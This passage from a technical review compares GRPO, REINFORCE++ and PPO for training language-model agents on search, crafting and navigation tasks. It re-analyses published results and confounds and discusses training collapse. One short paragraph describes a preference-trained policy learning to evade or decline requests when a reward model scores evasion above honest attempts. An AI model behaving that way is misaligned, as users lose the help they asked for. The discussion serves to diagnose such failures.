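| 3B with GRPO | 75.00 | 93.33 | 25.75 |
| 7B before training | 42.00 | 66.67 | 18.75 |
| 7B with REINFORCE++ | 73.00 | 84.44 | 24.00 |
| 7B with GRPO | 83.00 | 92.22 | 34.00 |

GRPO won all six comparisons. With the smaller model it won by 12 to 47 points, which is too much for test noise to explain. With the larger model, its leads of 10 points on TextCraft and 8 on BabyAI are less certain. The scores imply that these tests have 100 and 90 tasks, so each lead is about 1.7 standard errors. GRPO's 10-point lead on the 400 search questions is about three standard errors.

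The 7-billion-parameter GRPO model scores 89 on TextCraft in the main results but 83 in the comparison, which also hints at how much separate runs or evaluations can differ. Xi and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage matters more than model size, because the small model trained with GRPO outscored the large one trained with REINFORCE++. On TextCraft and search, however, that lead is only about two points.

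The most informative result may be the small REINFORCE++ model's score of 13.25 on search. The untrained model scored 13.50, so the model apparently learned nothing from training. Such a complete failure is usually a sign of unsuitable settings or an error in the code, either of which would make the run a poor measure of the algorithm.

Xi and colleagues report that GRPO used eight attempts per task, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a KL coefficient of 0.001 for these tasks. They don't give separate settings for REINFORCE++ or say which variant they used. They describe it as REINFORCE with clipping and a KL penalty, which fits the plain variant better. If REINFORCE++ sampled only one attempt per task, GRPO may also have learned from eight times as many attempts.

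The code adds further uncertainty. In its documentation, also titled *AgentGym-RL*, Xi notes that the team revised how the underlying library, verl, computes advantages for REINFORCE++ to make them correct over several turns. This calculation is easy to get wrong because a record of several turns alternates between tokens the policy wrote and tokens the environment returned. Code that resets the running sum of rewards at every environment token would credit only the last turn, so the agent would learn almost nothing about the earlier ones.

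### Does a learned baseline explain GRPO's lead?

Xi and colleagues attribute the result to variance. They write that REINFORCE++ learns from the reward for the whole attempt, which is noisy over many turns, while GRPO compares actions with a learned baseline. But GRPO's baseline is a group average, not a learned one, and its advantages also depend on the reward for the whole attempt.

A corrected version of the argument could still work. If they ran the plain variant, GRPO's group mean removed the differences between easy and hard tasks, and the batch mean did not. The scores before training give a rough idea of how much this matters. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 35% of TextCraft's easiest tasks, 7% of the next level and none of the harder ones. Write $p_d$ for the success rate at difficulty level $d$, $w_d$ for that level's share of the tasks and $\bar p$ for the overall success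 rate. The share of the reward's variance that lies between levels is

$$\frac{\sum_d w_d\,(p_d - \bar p)^2}{\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)} \approx \frac{0.0216}{0.1204} \approx 18\%.$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model, which started with success rates of 81%, 41% and 0%, the share is 39%. Both figures are lower limits because tasks at the same level also differ in difficulty. By this estimate, a group baseline would help the larger model more, but GRPO's lead was largest with the smaller one. Removing the differences between levels is therefore unlikely to fully explain that lead.

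Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. The smaller model rarely succeeded at first. In TextCraft, a success requires a correct sequence of crafting steps, which is hard to guess, so rare successes are worth reinforcing. In the experiment with 30 AIME questions, the extra weight could have reinforced lucky guesses. The division may therefore have helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, though neither team tested this.

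GRPO, the main algorithm in *AgentGym-RL*, was not always stable either. In the search environment, with everything else unchanged, training with a limit of ten turns per attempt raised reward quickly and then collapsed, while a limit of five was stable but levelled off. Xi and colleagues addressed this by starting with a low limit and raising it in stages. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the search score from 34.00 to 38.25 and the BabyAI score from 92.22 to 96.67.

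### PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE for search agents

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE on Search-R1, an existing system in which a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for 600 steps, with a reward of 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference. They then tested the models on three sets of single-hop questions, which require one fact, and four sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several.

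They report overall accuracies of 43.7% for REINFORCE, 43.3% for GRPO and 42.2% for PPO with the larger model. The order depends on an inconsistency in how they averaged. The figures for REINFORCE and GRPO are the midpoint between the single-hop and multi-hop averages, while PPO's is the mean of all seven datasets, which gives the harder multi-hop questions more weight. Treating the methods alike removes PPO's deficit:

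| Method | Single-hop average | Multi-hop average | Overall as reported | Midpoint of the two averages | Mean of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 52.0 | 35.4 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO | 51.2 | 35.5 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| PPO | 52.0 | 34.8 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 42.2 |

By either measure, the three methods are within 0.4 points of each other. The ranking is clearer with the smaller model, where REINFORCE averaged 32.8% over the seven datasets and PPO averaged 29.7%. GRPO's reported average is 31.5%, although its seven scores average 32.0%.

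PPO also had less data. It sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO and REINFORCE sampled five. The batch size was 512, which is not a multiple of five, so the figure is probably the number of prompts. In that case, PPO learned from about 307,000 responses over the 600 steps, and the other two methods from about 1.5 million. PPO's accuracy with the larger model was nearly equal to theirs, which would then be a good result for PPO.

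The methods differed more in how many searches they made:

| Method | Searches per single-hop question | Searches per multi-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1.02 | 1.68 |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 1.84 |
| PPO | 1.96 | 1.98 |

Xu and colleagues think PPO's critic was biased and failed to penalise unnecessary searches. The reward didn't penalise them either, since a correct answer earned 1 whether the model searched once or twice. PPO's policy may have settled into making extra searches because they didn't lower its reward. The smaller model made one search per question under all three algorithms, so extra searching isn't a general property of PPO. A developer who wants fewer searches should include a penalty for them in the reward.

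GRPO often collapsed during training at both model sizes, while PPO and REINFORCE converged. GRPO's final scores are close to those of the other two, so they presumably come from checkpoints saved before a collapse.

### Which REINFORCE was it?

The REINFORCE in this study is not REINFORCE++. Xu and colleagues cite Williams's original algorithm and don't mention batch normalisation or clipping.

Their account of the baseline is contradictory. They explain the results by saying that REINFORCE uses no external baseline and so avoids the noise of group averages, but in their detailed settings both REINFORCE and GRPO sample five responses per prompt to estimate the baseline. If the settings are right, their REINFORCE is close to RLOO, and noise in the group average can't explain why GRPO was less stable, because both methods had it.

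The remaining difference would then be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If four of five responses are correct, subtracting the group mean gives the wrong one an advantage of −0.8, and dividing by the standard deviation changes this to −2. The result is consistent with the earlier experiments on clipping, where large negative updates were a likely cause of collapse.

The KL penalty may also have acted more strongly on REINFORCE. Both methods used a coefficient of 0.001, but in the same group, GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and REINFORCE's undivided advantages have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the penalty was in the loss, it was therefore 2.5 times as strong relative to the reward under REINFORCE. This may not have mattered much with so small a coefficient, but it is another way in which identical settings were not equivalent.

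### When a model stops answering

In the same study, Xu and colleagues replaced the exact-match reward with an F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, and PPO training became unstable. When the model's score fell sharply, the share of questions it answered also fell sharply, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. They call this unusual kind of collapse *answer avoidance*.

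When a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, a policy can't raise its expected reward by not answering, because any attempt has some chance of earning a reward. A policy that stops answering is therefore not exploiting the reward function, contrary to the explanation that it does so because not answering is easier and avoids the risk of being wrong.

Likelihood displacement, described earlier, is a more plausible cause. Correct and wrong answers begin with the same marker, so updates that make wrong answers less likely can also make the marker less likely. Once the policy rarely answers, nearly every response receives zero reward, which leaves little signal for the policy to learn to answer again.

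Their remedy was to subtract 0.1 from the reward when a response contained no search and another 0.1 when it contained no answer. A group of five shows why such a small penalty can work. Suppose that all five responses include a search, but one gives a wrong answer and four give none:

| | Wrong answer | No answer (each of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without the penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with the penalty | 0 | −0.1 |
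| Advantage with the penalty, group mean subtracted | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Advantage with the penalty, GRPO | 2 | −0.5 |

The group contributes nothing without the penalty, but adding it reinforces even a wrong answer, which keeps the policy answering until it gets some questions right. GRPO would turn this small difference in reward into a full-sized update, which would help here.

Answer avoidance could explain GRPO's collapses, but this has not been established. Xu and colleagues measured the falling answer rate in PPO runs with the F1 reward, while the GRPO runs used exact match. Exact match, like F1, rewards a missing answer and a wrong answer equally. In one of their samples from a collapsed PPO run with exact match, the model behaves similarly, repeating a candidate answer in its reasoning without ever submitting it. Logging the answer rate during GRPO runs would settle the question.

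Preference training rarely produces an exact tie of this kind, because a reward model gives an evasive reply its own score. If that score is higher than the score for an honest but imperfect attempt, the policy will learn to evade, which is ordinary over-optimisation. The share of replies that decline or avoid the request is therefore worth logging in a preference run too.

The study also shows how small the choice of algorithm can be beside other decisions. These are mean accuracies over the seven datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model:

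| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO: drop the instruction to reason before every action | 40.3 | 42.2 |
| PPO: replace exact match with F1 | 42.2 | 39.1 |
| PPO: add the two penalties to F1 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Exact match: replace PPO with REINFORCE | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| F1 with penalties: replace PPO with REINFORCE | 42.9 | 44.2 |

Accuracy changed by two to four points when the prompt or the reward changed, and by 0.3 to 1.3 points when the algorithm changed. Even these smaller differences may not come from the algorithm, because REINFORCE also had more responses per prompt.

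### Batch against group normalisation

None of these comparisons isolates the choice between one standard deviation for the batch and one for each prompt. Hu and colleagues cite three later projects that come closer, all on reasoning tasks, and present them as third-party validation of REINFORCE++:

| Project | What it tested | Finding, as Hu and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| *Tricks or Traps?* | Batch and group standard deviations, in work that led to a recipe called LitePPO | The batch standard deviation gave more stable training and better generalisation |
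| ScaleRL | Both normalisations, in experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours | Batch normalisation was "slightly superior" in compute efficiency and final performance |
| DLER | Both normalisations when training cuts off long outputs | Accuracy stayed stable with batch normalisation and declined with group normalisation |

*Tricks or Traps?* is not clearly independent of *REINFORCE++*, because Jian Hu, the name of the first author of *REINFORCE++*, also appears in its author list. Its experiments may still be right, but they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. LitePPO is also close to the method it supports, since it is REINFORCE++ with baseline plus a loss that weights all tokens equally.

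ScaleRL is the most useful of the three for judging the size of the effect, because it was large and compared the two normalisations directly. It found a slight advantage, which suggests that the choice of standard deviation seldom matters much with verifiable rewards. That choice alone is unlikely to explain GRPO's 47-point lead or the difference between total failure and 40% on new questions. Gaps that large probably have other causes, such as the baseline, the number of responses, the settings or the code.

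The choice may matter more in a condition described in DLER, where training cuts off long responses and gives them no reward. A correct but long response then gets the same reward as a wrong one. Some groups contain only one rewarded response, which was merely shorter than the others, and GRPO gives it the largest possible advantage. This case is closer to preference training than the other two because its reward errors depend on the text. It therefore offers some support for batch normalisation with a reward model, though the errors come from a length limit rather than a model of human preferences.

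### Why the rankings conflict

Laying the experiments side by side shows that they did not compare the same algorithms:

| Experiment | Version of REINFORCE | Responses per prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, mathematics and logic | REINFORCE++, plain | Several for both methods | Ahead of GRPO on logic puzzles, about level on MATH-500 |
| Hu and colleagues, tool use | REINFORCE++ with baseline | Several for REINFORCE++ and GRPO | Ahead of GRPO by 1.5 points and PPO by 2.3 |
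| Xi and colleagues | REINFORCE++, variant not named | 8 for GRPO, not given for REINFORCE++ | Behind GRPO by 8 to 47 points |
| Xu and colleagues, 7B model | REINFORCE, apparently with a group baseline | 5, and 1 for PPO | All three about equal |
| Xu and colleagues, 3B model | The same | 5, and 1 for PPO | Ahead of GRPO by about 1 point and PPO by 3 |

The version of REINFORCE++ used matters most in these comparisons. It matched GRPO or did slightly better wherever it definitely or apparently had a group baseline. Its only clear loss was on long tasks with rare successes, in an experiment that probably used the plain version. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' advice to use the baseline for tool use, so the results from Xi and colleagues may be evidence against the plain version more than against REINFORCE++ used as recommended.

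The number of responses sampled per prompt affects both the baseline and the amount of data. If PPO samples one response per prompt and the group methods sample five, comparing them after the same number of steps favours the group methods, unless batch size is measured in responses.

Rescaling the rewards can change how strongly a given $\beta$ restrains the policy. Small extra terms, such as the penalties for missing answers, also have more influence under GRPO when the main rewards in a group are equal.

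Tuning is the hardest of these to correct for. In all three papers, the method that did best is also the one used for the main results. Hu and colleagues favoured their own algorithm, Xi and colleagues used GRPO for their main experiments, and Xu and colleagues built their final system on REINFORCE, though they chose it after the comparison. Xu and colleagues also took their settings for PPO and GRPO from one earlier project and those for REINFORCE from another. None of the three papers reports giving each method the same number of trial runs.

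Developers' choices don't resolve the conflict. GLM-5.2's developers returned to a critic for long agent tasks, while Xi and colleagues used GRPO for theirs, and Xu and colleagues describe all three algorithms as widely used for search agents. A team's choice also depends on its existing software, its memory limits and the time its slowest responses take, so adoption is weak evidence of which algorithm learns best from a given set of rewards.
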